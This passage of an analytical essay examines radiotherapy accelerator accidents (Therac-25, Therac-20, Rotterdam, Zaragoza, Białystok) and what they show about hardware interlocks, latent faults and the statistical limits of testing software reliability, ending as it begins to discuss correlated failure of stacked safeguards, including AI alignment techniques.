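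Leveson's strongest criticism was of probabilistic risk assessment. She argued that engineers who knew enough about a specific software flaw to assign it a probability could simply fix it. She wanted them to design for the worst case instead.

This argument works well for known flaws. For unknown ones, engineers can try to estimate a rate from experience, but experience supports only modest claims. If a program runs for n hours without a failure, and future use resembles past use, the upper limit on its failure rate at 95% confidence is about

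3 / n per hour

Even without a single failure, AECL's 2,700 hours of use would therefore support an upper limit on the failure rate of only about one per 900 hours. Nobody could have derived a probability of 10⁻¹¹ from that record.

The engineers' reply that safety decisions need numbers is partly right, because doctors and regulators sometimes have to compare risks. In February 1987 the FDA let clinics continue treating patients whose need outweighed the danger, and a doctor could hardly make that judgment without some idea of how often the machine overdosed people. At the Tyler clinic, the rate was roughly 0.4%, or two overdoses among somewhat more than 500 patients.

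That figure is a count of past events that others can check, so it would meet the SUBSAFE standard that Leveson holds up as a model. Her position therefore allows some of the numbers that doctors and engineers need. It excludes figures based on no record of failures, such as AECL's probability that the computer would select the wrong energy.

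## Accelerators that kept their hardware interlocks

If the Therac-20's independent protective circuits could have prevented the Tyler overdoses, a Therac-20 with the same software fault should have shut down instead of burning a patient. In 1986 Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago's Joint Center for Radiation Therapy, found that his Therac-20 had apparently been shutting down in this way for as long as the centre had owned it.

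### Borger's blown fuses

Therac-20 users heard informally about the Tyler accidents from clinics that had a Therac-25, and began checking their own machines for the same fault. Borger could not reproduce it at first. Leveson and Turner report that two months later he connected it with a long-standing minor problem.

The centre used its Therac-20 to teach students in a radiation therapy school. Whenever a new class started, fuses blew and breakers tripped, shutting the machine down, sometimes three times in a week. Then the problem would disappear for months. Borger realised that new students made many different mistakes at the console and corrected them in unusual ways. He experimented with editing sequences, found that certain ones coincided with blown fuses, and concluded that the Therac-25 bug was responsible. He told the FDA, which notified Therac-20 users in December 1986.

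Because the protective circuits kept the beam off, the fault only blew fuses and wasted the centre's time. This is an example of masking, in which one safety layer absorbs the effects of a fault in another, so that people miss the fault or take it for a nuisance. The blown fuses were also misleading because they looked like an electrical problem. A technician who replaces a fuse and sees the machine working again has little reason to suspect the program.

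The students had in effect been testing the software at random. At Tyler, an experienced operator triggered the fault twice in two years, while a new class in Chicago could trip the machine three times in a week. The fault may therefore have occurred far more often on the Chicago machine, where it did no harm. The published account does not specify whether a patient was on the table during any of these trips, so they may not have been near misses.

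### What the comparison supports

The Therac-20 and Therac-25 apparently had the same bug, but only the Therac-25, which lacked the protective circuits, injured anyone. The way the Tyler overdoses happened strengthens the evidence that the circuits made the difference. The beam was dangerous partly because the scanning magnets were not spreading it, and the Therac-20's circuits monitored scanning. A shared bug is also plausible because AECL reused the Therac-20's electron routines in the Therac-25.

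However, the claim that the bug was the same rests on Borger's experiments at one console, and nobody has published a comparison of the code. It is also puzzling that beginners set off the trips in Chicago, since the operator had to make the correction quickly on the Therac-25. The students may have tried so many edits that some met the conditions, or the timing may have been different on the Therac-20. The fault could also have been similar to the one at Tyler but not identical.

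It is also unclear why the fuses blew. A fuse normally protects equipment from excess current, but Leveson and Turner credit separate monitoring circuits with keeping the beam off. They do not explain how the fuses and these circuits were connected.

The Therac-25 also differed from the Therac-20 in its higher maximum energy, folded accelerator and source of microwave power, and AECL had designed it around the computer. Nobody disabled the Therac-20's circuits to see whether the editing fault would then produce an overdose. The comparison also covers only the Tyler fault, because there is no published evidence on whether the Therac-20's program contained the counter that overflowed at Yakima.

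Borger's finding is therefore good evidence that independent hardware can stop a particular software fault from reaching a patient. It cannot show how much safer the Therac-20 was overall, or that its circuits would have stopped every fault in the program.

### Formal models of both machines

In a model, a researcher can change the interlock and keep everything else the same, a comparison that nobody made on the real machines. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, the 2023 study that searched for dangerous sequences of operator actions, made this comparison for the two Theracs. It modeled each Therac as a set of state machines, which are diagrams of the states a device can be in and the actions that move it between them.

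Each model had three parts: a terminal, a beam emitter and a turntable that carried the flattening filter. A fourth state machine described the operator's normal procedure, which was to choose a mode, press enter, wait for "beam ready" and press B. The safety requirement was

G (XFIRED → FLATMODE)

G stands for "always", so the formula requires the filter to be in place whenever the machine fires an X-ray beam.

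The two models differed only in the beam emitter. The Therac-20 model represented the hardware interlock as an extra emitter state, "switching mode". The emitter stayed in this state until the filter had rotated into place, and only then could it enter X-ray mode.

Both models were safe as long as the operator followed the normal procedure, so the Therac-25 would have passed an ordinary check of its design against its intended use. The study then looked at deviations, which are actions outside the normal procedure, such as pressing the up arrow after choosing a mode. A machine is "robust" to a set of deviations if the operator can make any of them, in any combination, without breaking the safety requirement. Machine A is at least as robust as machine B if A is robust to every set of deviations that B is robust to.

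By this measure, the Therac-20 was strictly more robust, meaning it could handle everything the Therac-25 could and more. They differed in one scenario, where the operator types "e" for electrons, possibly presses enter, then moves the cursor up and changes the mode to "x". On the Therac-25 model, the operator could then fire an X-ray beam before the filter arrived. Pressing enter or the up arrow repeatedly was harmless on both.

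*NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations*, published in June 2026, found the same vulnerable step by a different method. Its Therac-25 model allowed 64 conceivable operator transitions, so checking every combination could require up to 2⁶⁴ cases. To narrow the search, the researchers asked a language model, GPT-5.2, which deviations were physically realistic. It proposed nine, and the researchers judged six of them feasible. A conventional program then tested all 512 combinations of the nine. The largest safe combination contained seven deviations, including pressing enter repeatedly, but choosing the mode a second time was unsafe.

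This is useful evidence about the method but adds little about the machine. The 2026 study took its Therac-25 model from the 2023 study, with which it shares an author, and did not model the Therac-20. A second language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, proposed 21 deviations for the same system, but only six were also on the first model's list, so the choice of language model affected what the program tested.

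### The software-only repair

The 2023 study also tested a repaired Therac-25 model with no added hardware. In this version, the terminal ignored all keystrokes from when it displayed "beam ready" until the turntable was in position. The repaired model was exactly as robust as the Therac-20.

Leveson and Turner accepted that engineers can build protection against software errors into the software, but they also argued that complex programs always contain another bug. The equivalence in the model does not answer this objection. It does seem to undermine the case for hardware interlocks, because a manufacturer could save the cost of the extra circuits if a change to the terminal gives the same protection.

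The study considered only deviations by the operator and assumed that the terminal, emitter and turntable always behaved as specified. The counter overflow at Yakima was a program fault, so the analysis does not cover it. If a similar overflow caused the repaired terminal to skip its keyboard lock, the operator could again trigger the beam too early. On a machine with a hardware interlock, a separate circuit would still block the beam. The two designs are therefore equally safe only if the software works as its designers intended, and interlocks are there mainly for cases where it does not.

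The repair also might not have prevented the Tyler accidents. In the model, the operator changes "e" to "x", and the danger is that the filter arrives late. The Tyler operator changed "x" to "e", and only the beam settings were wrong. In both cases X-ray-mode current reaches the patient without a filter, so the study's safety requirement was suitable. But in Tyler, a terminal that waited only for the turntable would have accepted the command to fire, because the turntable was in the right place for the corrected prescription.

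In the 2026 study, the researchers describe the vulnerable step as "the exact race condition" behind the real accidents. That is too strong, because they built the original model from Leveson and Turner's published description, not from AECL's code. The models are better evidence that re-selecting the mode is dangerous in a design of this type, and that an interlock on the filter removes the danger whatever the operator types.

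### Rotterdam, 1988

If hardware interlocks were enough, there should have been few serious accidents with the Sagittaire and the Neptune, the CGR machines on which the Therac-20 and the Therac-6 were based, or with related machines. Accident counts alone cannot test this properly, because they do not show how many of the machines were in use or for how long. Individual accidents can still show how a patient might be injured despite an interlock.

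One such accident involved a Sagittaire that a cancer centre in Rotterdam had installed in 1974. In September 1988 a man who had just finished X-ray treatment for prostate cancer came back with burns on his right arm, chest and head, far outside the treatment area. Doctors estimated the dose to his skin at 10 to 20 grays (1,000 to 2,000 rads). The accelerator had been unstable for much of August, and the temperature control in one of its equipment rooms had been malfunctioning. The staff had checked the beam almost daily and never switched off the interlocks during treatment.

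*Possible leakage radiation during malfunctioning of a Sagittaire accelerator* (Woudstra, Huizenga and van de Poel, 1993) describes a three-month investigation. The investigators suspected that the electron beam had drifted off course and struck the wall of the steel tube that carried it towards the treatment head. Electrons scattered from the wall could then have passed through the plastic cover and reached the patient. The team deliberately misadjusted one component after another and measured the radiation outside the normal beam, using a dummy in the patient's position.

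Most of the misadjustments stopped the beam, but one combination let the machine run quite steadily while about 4 grays per minute leaked onto the dummy. That combination was a wrong current in a magnet that centred the beam and a change in the frequency of the microwave source. The machine's dose monitor, which measured only the treatment beam, showed 20 monitor units per minute, compared with a reference rate of 400.

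The Sagittaire had an interlock for this situation, which was supposed to stop the machine if the measured dose rate was too low. The interlock worked, but its threshold was also set at 20 units per minute, too low to catch this fault. Woudstra and colleagues concluded that a threshold of 50 would have prevented the leak.

They could not prove that this had happened to the patient. The cooling problems could have shifted the microwave frequency, and an imbalance in the dose monitor, which technicians repaired that August, could have affected the magnet. But even the highest leakage they measured could explain the burns only if the man's skin was extremely sensitive, though he had reported unusual sensitivity to sunlight. Still, the experiment showed that a Sagittaire could leak a large dose without tripping its interlocks.

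The Therac-20 kept the safety hardware of the machine it came from, so it may have had a similar adjustable threshold, but there is no evidence of how clinics set it. Borger's trips show that the scanning protection worked on his machine, but not whether its other interlocks worked.

### Zaragoza, 1990

The accident at the university hospital in Zaragoza, Spain, began with a hardware failure and a bad repair. It injured at least 27 patients, 11 of whom died from the overexposure, making it much deadlier than the Therac-25 accidents.

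The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets international radiation safety standards, uses the case in its training courses. According to its *Major accidents in radiotherapy related to treatment units (b)*, the linac lost its electron beam on 5 December 1990, and staff recorded only a time and the word "breakdown" in the daily treatment log. A technician from General Electric-CGR, the successor to CGR, was already at the clinic to service a cobalt machine. He took a first look at the linac and postponed the work until the next working day, 7 December.

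The technician got the beam back, but afterward an instrument on the control panel always showed 36 MeV, the machine's maximum electron energy, whatever energy the operator selected. The clinic treated patients from 10 to 20 December. *Accidental overirradiation syndrome* (1993), a short journal report on the case, confirms that they received the highest beam energy, so the reading was correct. The report also notes that the first symptoms appeared only after a delay, even at doses far above normal, which may help explain why treatment continued for ten days.

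In Chicago the staff saw tripped fuses, and in Zaragoza they could see an energy reading that did not match the prescription. Both were signs of a real fault, but both machines stayed in use. The Therac-20's circuits in Chicago stopped the beam without anyone having to interpret the tripped fuses, whereas the Zaragoza reading could protect patients only if someone acted on it.

The hospital had a maintenance contract with General Electric-CGR, so the accelerator was probably a CGR design, though not necessarily a Sagittaire. The case is weaker evidence about interlocks than Rotterdam, because it is unclear which protective circuits the machine had or how the repair affected them. It does show that a serious accident of this kind can happen without a software bug. *Leçons tirées de l'accident d'un accélérateur linéaire de l'hôpital de Saragosse* (2009), a review from a Madrid hospital's radiation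 protection department, reports that the accident considerably changed Spain's rules on protecting patients from radiation.

### Białystok, 2001

The clearest example of a hidden fault inside an interlock comes from Białystok, Poland, and involves a machine directly linked to the Therac line. The IAEA's *Accidental Overexposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Białystok* (2004) identifies it as a NEPTUN 10P, a version of CGR's Neptune that a Polish company built under licence. Investigators were told that the company had kept the French control and safety circuits but replaced some components with similar ones. Unlike the Therac-6, the NEPTUN could deliver both electrons and X-rays.

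On 27 February 2001 a power cut stopped the machine while it was treating a patient with electrons after breast cancer surgery. She had received 5 of her 155 monitor units. The hospital's chief physicist restarted the machine, let it warm up and checked the controls. Power cuts were common in the area, occasionally two in a day, and the machine had always worked normally afterwards. The manual required dose measurements after some emergency shutdowns, but not after power cuts.

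When treatment resumed, the console showed about 100 monitor units per minute instead of the usual 290 to 300. The physicist lengthened the backup timer setting so that the patient would receive her full dose at the slower rate. The clinic then treated four more patients. Some reported itching, burning or an unusual feeling, and a doctor who examined them found a skin reaction that a normal dose could not explain. The staff stopped using the machine.

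That day the clinic's physicists measured a dose rate 37 times normal for the electron beam they had been using. The next morning an engineer found a broken fuse in the dose monitor's power supply and a broken diode, D29, in an interlock circuit.

The fuse explains the overdose because a single power supply fed both of the machine's ion chambers through it. Without their normal voltage, the chambers collected too little charge and gave a low reading. A control circuit compared that reading with the dose rate the operator had selected and increased the current in the electron gun's filament to make up the difference. The reading stayed low, so the circuit drove the current up to its limit. The failure of the chambers therefore caused the enormous beam at Białystok, whereas at Tyler the beam had overwhelmed working chambers.

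The interlock should have prevented this. During the start-up sequence, the machine tested its dose monitor. If the monitor failed the test, a signal travelled through diode D29 to a circuit that blocked the beam. Because the diode was broken, the signal never reached that circuit. The console showed a green light, and the operator could continue.

In June 2001 inspectors and engineers recreated the faults on the same machine. They removed the fuse, first with the diode connected and then with the diode disconnected. The second row of the table is inferred from how the circuit worked. The other rows describe normal operation and the test results.

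| Fuse | Diode D29 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Working | Normal treatment |
| Working | Broken | Treatment looks normal, but the interlock cannot act |
| Broken | Working | The interlock keeps the beam off |
| Broken | Broken | The beam comes on at a far higher dose rate, and the console shows a low one |

The second row describes a latent fault, which a clinic could have for years without noticing anything wrong. The manufacturer and a Warsaw university both thought it unlikely that the power cut had broken the diode without damaging anything else on its circuit board. The manufacturer suggested that earlier soldering might have damaged it. If so, the interlock had already failed when the fuse broke, and a single new fault was enough to cause the accident. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because nobody had tested the diode before the accident.

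Another safeguard was a limit on the filament current, which a technician could set just above the normal value, for example at 1.12 amperes when the normal current was about 1.10. Like the threshold in Rotterdam, the limit at Białystok was set too loosely to help. It allowed about 1.4 to 1.5 amperes. An IAEA team found that at 1.5 amperes the machine delivered more than 100 grays per minute, compared with about 4.5 in normal use.

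All five patients needed surgery, but the doses they received are less certain than the cause. A Polish government mission had estimated about 8 grays per patient, and the inspectors who recreated the faults in June put the maximum at 25 grays. The IAEA team's measurements suggested 100 grays or more for a typical treatment. Tests on rib samples from three of the patients gave values as high as 60 to 80 grays (6,000 to 8,000 rads), similar to the estimate for the second Yakima patient. These samples are probably the best evidence, since they came from the patients themselves.

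The manufacturer had at first questioned the clinic's measurements, arguing that the NEPTUN's construction made such a high dose rate impossible. AECL had told Kennestone and Tyler much the same about the Therac-25. Manufacturers can evidently believe that a design rules out an overdose even when the machine has hardware interlocks, and the interlocks may even strengthen that belief.

### Testing the safeguard itself

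The Białystok accident required more failures than the accidents at Tyler. The fuse and the diode both had to break, the current limit had to be too high, and the staff had to continue despite a reading that was a third of its normal value. Needing several failures is how defence in depth should work, and it supports the case for hardware layers. But the broken diode and the high limit could have existed long before the accident without anyone noticing.

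How much this matters depends on how often someone tests the interlock. If an interlock fails without warning at a rate of λ per year, and a technician tests it every T years, the fraction of the time it spends broken is about

λ × T / 2

A hardware interlock that fails once in 20 years on average would be broken 2.5% of the time if it were tested yearly, and less than 0.01% of the time if it were tested daily. If nobody ever tests it, it will eventually fail and stay broken.

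The IAEA cites a 1998 international standard for medical accelerators that requires the device limiting an extreme overdose to be tested between treatments or before each one. The standard also calls for designs in which no single fault creates a hazard. The NEPTUN was designed before these rules, and one blown fuse disabled both of its ion chambers, so neither could back up the other.

The start-up test at Białystok missed the fault because it tested the dose monitor but not the path from the monitor to the interlock. The circuit blocked the beam only if it received a fault signal, so a broken connection had the same effect as a working monitor. A safer circuit would have allowed the beam only while it received an "all clear" signal. A broken diode would then have stopped treatment until someone repaired it.

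The Therac-25's turntable check at Yakima had the same weakness in software. Both machines allowed the beam to turn on when there was no warning, and the warning was missing because a byte had overflowed in the Therac-25 and a diode had failed in the other machine.

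## What theory says about faults hidden behind a safety layer

By the end of the 1980s, safety researchers were describing the problem behind Borger's blown fuses in general terms. In *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, a paper for a 1989 conference in Tokyo, Jens Rasmussen called it the fallacy of defence in depth. Layers of protection keep a single fault from causing an accident, but they also keep it from visibly changing how the system behaves. The staff therefore have no reason to look for the fault, and it stays in place until other faults occur as well.

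Rasmussen contrasted hidden faults with the slips drivers make in Paris rush-hour traffic. Drivers survive because they see the effect of a slip at once and can correct it, but a maintenance worker who disables one of several protections in a chemical plant sees no effect. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes the same problem in a Boeing 737 rudder control with two slides, one of which did most of the work while the other was a backup. In 1995 the US aviation regulator objected that the backup slide could fail unnoticed, leaving the aircraft one failure away from disaster for long periods.

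### How hidden faults accumulate

Rasmussen thought that engineers could gain more by finding hidden faults sooner than by making them rarer. Suppose a certain kind of fault arises *a* times a year and lasts *D* years on average before someone finds it. If both numbers are small, the probability that such a fault is present at a given moment is about

a × D

and the probability that two unrelated faults of this kind are present together is about (a × D)². With one fault every ten years and a year to find each, two faults coincide 1% of the time. If the staff find each fault within a month, the figure falls to about 0.007%.

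In this formula, halving *a* helps exactly as much as halving *D*, but *D* is easier to reduce in practice. Regular checks can cut the duration of a hidden fault from years to days, whereas nobody knows how to make people hundreds of times less error-prone. A design fault in software is there from the first day, so only its duration can still be reduced.

Finding such faults takes deliberate effort, and Rasmussen expected organisations to neglect it. Companies constantly look for ways to save time and money, and they can see the savings but not the shrinking safety margin. AECL's decision to let operators copy the treatment-room values with the return key fits this description, because it saved time at every treatment and the loss of a check had no immediate effect. Rasmussen wanted companies to treat the assumptions in a risk analysis as conditions they must monitor for as long as the plant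 runs.

The psychologist James Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, applied a similar idea to people and organisations. Active failures are errors with an immediate effect, usually by front-line operators. Latent failures are decisions by designers, managers or regulators that do no harm until something triggers them. Reason compared them to pathogens in the body that cause disease only in combination with other factors. In these terms, the Tyler operator's quick correction only triggered a failure that AECL had built into the machine years before.

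Reason's evidence came from 180 reports of significant events at nuclear power plants in 1983 and 1984, which listed 387 root causes. He calculated that operators had started only about 8% of them. That figure matches the share of causes classed as failure to follow procedures, so a broader definition of operator error would give a higher percentage. The data still support his main point, since faulty procedures and documents accounted for about 22% of the causes and design deficiencies for another 33%.

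Reason conceded that his metaphor was far from a workable theory. It would be of little use, he wrote, if investigators could recognise latent failures only after the accident they had caused. With the Therac-25, the Hamilton consultant and the Canadian regulators identified the missing turntable interlock in 1985, before four of the six overdoses, but nobody found either of the two known software defects until it had apparently injured someone. Reason also warned that feedback improves safety only if managers act on it. AECL received the advice about the interlock but did not install one for more than a year.

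### Can an extra layer make a system less safe?

Rasmussen and Reason thought protected systems needed better management. The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents*, he argued that added warnings and safeguards make a system more complex and so create new kinds of accident. He was most concerned about systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and are so tightly linked that trouble spreads before operators understand it.

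One of Perrow's examples is the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that the builders had added as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow also argued that redundancy encourages people to take risks. The Yakima staff showed a mild case of this in 1986 when they ruled out an overdose partly because AECL had added safety devices to the machine.

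Scott Sagan developed the argument in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which responded to calls for more guards at US nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He gave three reasons why more guards might mean less security:

1. Common-mode error: one cause can defeat several guards at once.
2. Social shirking: each guard may rely on the others to do the work.
3. Overcompensation: people who feel better protected may take greater risks.

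In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards. The results supported two of the paper's three hypotheses. They show that extra guards can backfire under plausible assumptions, but not how often this happens at real sites.

Replying to Sagan in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, Bunn pointed out that such arguments show only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought. Extra guards might still bring a large benefit. The same reply works against Perrow. The Fermi accident proves that a safety device can cause a meltdown, but judging safety devices in general also requires counting the accidents they prevented, most of which leave no record.

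Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept much of Perrow's criticism of redundancy but argue that he overlooked other ways of making a system safer, such as removing a hazard, simplifying the design or adding an interlock. Engineers can also limit an accident's effects without foreseeing every cause, just as a ship's lifeboats are useful whatever makes it sink.

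How far Perrow's argument applies to the Therac-25 therefore depends on the layer. A switch that cuts the beam when the turntable is out of place adds few parts and new interactions, while a second program that supervised the first would add many more. The simple interlock could still mask a software fault, as the circuits in Chicago did, but the fault would injure someone only if the interlock failed or a later design left it out. A clinic that recorded and investigated every interlock trip could find the fault before either happened.

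### What a harm-free record proves

A short calculation shows how much a good safety record can hide. Suppose a system has an inner component, such as a treatment program, and an outer layer, such as a circuit that blocks the beam. Let

p = the probability that the inner component does something dangerous in one session

q = the probability that the outer layer misses a dangerous action when one occurs

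A patient is harmed only if the inner component does something dangerous and the safety layer fails to stop it. If p is the probability of the first event in a session and q is the probability of the second once the first has happened, the probability of harm in that session is p × q. This holds even if the two tend to fail together, because q covers only the sessions in which the inner component has already done something dangerous.

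If the sessions are independent and alike, the probability of n sessions without harm is (1 − pq)ⁿ. To find the highest value of pq that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, statisticians usually set this probability to 5%:

(1 − pq)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives pq ≈ 3 / n

The "rule of three" gives an upper limit on pq at 95% confidence. After 30,000 sessions without harm, that limit is about 10⁻⁴, or one injury in 10,000 sessions.

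We cannot tell from the record how this small number divides between p and q. If the outer layer misses one dangerous action in 1,000, then q is 10⁻³ and p could be as high as 0.1, which means the inner component could be doing something dangerous in one session in ten without having injured anyone. If a later model reuses that component without the outer layer, one session in ten could injure a patient.

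The table shows four systems for which pq is exactly 10⁻⁴. Each would have a 5% chance of completing 30,000 sessions without harm.

| p | q | Expected trips in 30,000 sessions | Harm rate without the outer layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 2,997 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 297 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 27 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |

Without its outer layer, the first of these systems is a thousand times more dangerous than the last. Counting trips makes the systems easy to tell apart, which is impossible from injuries alone.

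### What trips can add

If the outer layer tripped k times in n sessions, and every trip was a response to a real danger, then

p ≈ k / (n × (1 − q))

For a layer that misses very little, this is k / n. Twelve trips in 30,000 sessions would put p at about 4 × 10⁻⁴, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 7 × 10⁻⁴. That is far more informative than the limit of 0.1 from the injury record alone.

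Trips are useful evidence only if someone finds out what caused them. A layer may trip when nothing dangerous has happened, and a raw count then overestimates p. This error is on the safe side, but it can make the count useless. The therapist who saw an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days could not have identified one dangerous event among them by counting.

If the outer layer never trips, the inner component may be safe, but the layer may also have failed, as the interlock in Białystok had. To find out which, engineers have to test the layer by deliberately creating the dangerous condition. If it stops every one of 3,000 test cases, the rule of three puts q at no more than about 10⁻³.

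Together, the two kinds of evidence set a much lower limit on the harm rate than an injury record does. With p at most 7 × 10⁻⁴ and q at most 10⁻³, the harm rate is at most about 7 × 10⁻⁷, less than a hundredth of the limit from 30,000 harmless sessions. This calculation assumes that the test cases are as hard to catch as the dangerous actions that occur in real use, and engineers would have to justify that assumption separately.

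The Therac-20's safety record put a limit on pq, but AECL treated it as evidence about p. De Florio (2016) makes a similar criticism in *Software Assumptions Failure Tolerance*. He writes that nobody told the Therac-25's designers about the older machines' trips, so they assumed the reused software had no faults. He argues that such reports would have shown them that rare combinations of events could produce extremely strong beams.

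That is plausible, but the evidence does not establish it. The published accounts do not date the first trips in Chicago, so it is unclear whether any happened before AECL finished designing the Therac-25. Borger also regarded the blown fuses as a nuisance until he heard about the Tyler accidents. A report that a teaching machine sometimes blew fuses would have helped AECL only if its engineers had looked for the cause in the program.

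### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

The Therac-25 had little hardware between the program and the patient, so a clean record would have been fairly direct evidence about the software. But even without a failure, AECL's 2,700 hours of use could support an upper limit no lower than about 1.1 × 10⁻³ failures per hour.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calls anything worse than 10⁻³ failures per hour "low reliability." The 2,700 hours were not quite enough to rule that out. If AECL's 1983 figure of 4 × 10⁻⁹ for selecting the wrong mode was an hourly rate, the company would have needed 750 million hours without a failure to support it, which eleven machines running 2,000 hours a year would take about 34,000 years to accumulate.

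Civil aviation requires a critical system to have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that this still leaves about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The target is therefore reasonable, but engineers cannot practically show by testing that a program meets it.

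Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, calculated how long such tests would take for a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. The system would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours before it failed. Testers would wait about 1.1 million years for a single copy to fail, or 114 years for the first failure among 10,000 copies running at once, and one failure would still not be enough for a reliable estimate.

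Removing bugs during testing does not shorten the required testing time enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the target, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. They also rejected multiplying the failure rates of several separately written versions as a shortcut, because nobody could test whether the versions failed independently at such low rates.

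They allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested very quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing would take about 16 months instead of 1.1 million years. A radiotherapy machine treats a few dozen patients a day, so a simulator could in principle run many years of treatments in a short time. But the tests would have to include realistic typing, such as a correction within eight seconds, and testers would need a way to recognise each wrong beam.

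Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different route. They used Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as a degree of belief and updates it as evidence arrives. For an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The observer can therefore give only even odds that a system with no failures so far will run for the same length of time again without one. After 2,700 hours without a failure, AECL could have used this formula to estimate an 11% chance that eleven machines would complete their first 22,000 hours without one.

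Someone who starts with a more favourable opinion of the system can reach a better figure, but most of the confidence then comes from that opinion. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, engineers want to show that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but they can test it for only 1,000 hours. They can conclude this only if they more or less believed it before the test.

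A developer's good reputation adds less than one might expect. If a method has produced n successful products in n attempts, and there was no earlier evidence about it, the probability that the next one will succeed is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

AECL had two earlier Theracs, so the formula gives 75% if both count as successes and the Therac-25 was a similar product. Both assumptions are generous, because the Therac-6 had no electron mode and the Therac-20's success depended partly on its interlocks.

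Testing stops being productive partly because some faults are rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running time. Testers find the frequent faults first, then wait longer for each smaller improvement. A program with many users can still fail often, because many very rare faults add up.

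Littlewood and Strigini's most practical suggestion was to design systems that do not need such reliable software. British nuclear guidelines took this approach, assuming that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands however good it seemed. Designers who need a lower accident rate have to add a separate safety mechanism, and it has to be simple. Littlewood and Strigini warned that moving a function into hardware does not help if the circuits are as complex as the program they replace, since design faults are then just as hard to rule out.

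*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter, explains how to calculate the benefit of a second channel. The first channel does the normal work, and the second, which is much simpler, can only bring the system to a safe state. Engineers estimate the probability that the first channel fails dangerously and the probability that the second contains any fault. If both are 10⁻³, their product is 10⁻⁶. The chapter then adds 10⁻⁵ for causes that could defeat both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement. These shared causes account for about nine-tenths of the total remaining risk of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

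### When past use counts as evidence

Companies often want to reuse a component because it has worked well elsewhere. Engineers call this a "proven in use" argument, and IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, gives guidance on it. The chapter on Littlewood and Rushby and Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, give much the same conditions:

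1. The software stays the same throughout. After a bug fix, it usually counts as a different component.
2. The old conditions of use are representative of the new ones, including the inputs and the surrounding equipment.
3. Users can detect every failure and they record all of them.
4. Someone records how long each copy was in use.

Even when all four conditions hold, demonstrating safety takes a lot of evidence. The standard's lowest safety level allows at most one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. To show that a system meets it, Schäbe and Braband give a minimum of 300,000 hours without such a failure, and the other chapter gives nearly 500,000. The gap is consistent with a difference in confidence level, since the rule of three, which applies at 95% confidence, becomes a rule of 4.6 at 99%.

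Schäbe and Braband use the Therac-25 as an example. They assume 20 machine-years of use between 1983 and 1987 and 20 patients a day, which gives about 100,000 treatments, half of them before the first accident. They compare those 50,000 treatments with the 300,000 hours, as if each treatment had taken an hour. The true operating time was probably shorter, so they are still right that the machine's clean record in June 1985 was too short to support even the lowest level.

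Under the same assumptions, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the accident rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ per treatment after 50,000 treatments without harm. Six overdoses in 100,000 treatments is the same rate, so the clean record before June 1985 was just about consistent with the accident rate for the whole period.

The second condition is the hardest to meet, because small changes in how people use software can have large effects. A program that handles one input correctly may fail on a slightly different one, whereas a bridge that carries 100 tonnes will also carry 99. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability figure applies only to a particular environment. They knew of no way to measure how demanding an environment is, so they could not convert a figure from one environment to another.

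The Ariane 5 rocket shows what can happen when the environment changes. Its guidance system reused software that had worked on the older Ariane 4, and the project reduced its testing because of that record. But Ariane 5 had a greater horizontal velocity, and a number that depended on it became too large for the 16 bits the program reserved. The backup computer ran the same software and failed in the same way. The rocket was lost about 40 seconds into its first flight in 1996. More clean flights of Ariane 4 would not have exposed the problem, because the number always fitted on the old flight path.

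AECL's reuse of the Therac-20 routines met none of the first three conditions. The company combined the routines with other code and ran them on a machine without the old protective circuits. The loss of those circuits was as important a change in the software's environment as Ariane 5's new flight path. The record of failures was also incomplete, because a dangerous software error on the Therac-20 could look like an electrical fault.

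A log of investigated trips from the Therac-20 would have been better evidence, because it would have measured how often the program itself went wrong. But that rate would have applied only to similar operators. In Chicago, the number of trips rose when new students arrived and then fell, although the program had not changed.

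## Experiments on whether stacked safeguards fail together

Designers often justify a stack of safeguards by multiplying the failure rates of its layers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an example with ten safety techniques, each of which fails 10% of the time. If the techniques fail independently, the probability that all ten fail at once is

0.1¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰

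or one in ten billion. A single technique that fails only 1% of the time would be a hundred million times worse. But if all ten fail in exactly the same situations, the probability is still 10%, and nine of them add nothing.

The product p × q for an inner component and its outer layer allows for correlation, but the ten-layer calculation uses a separate overall failure rate for each layer. For two layers with overall failure rates p₁ and p₂,

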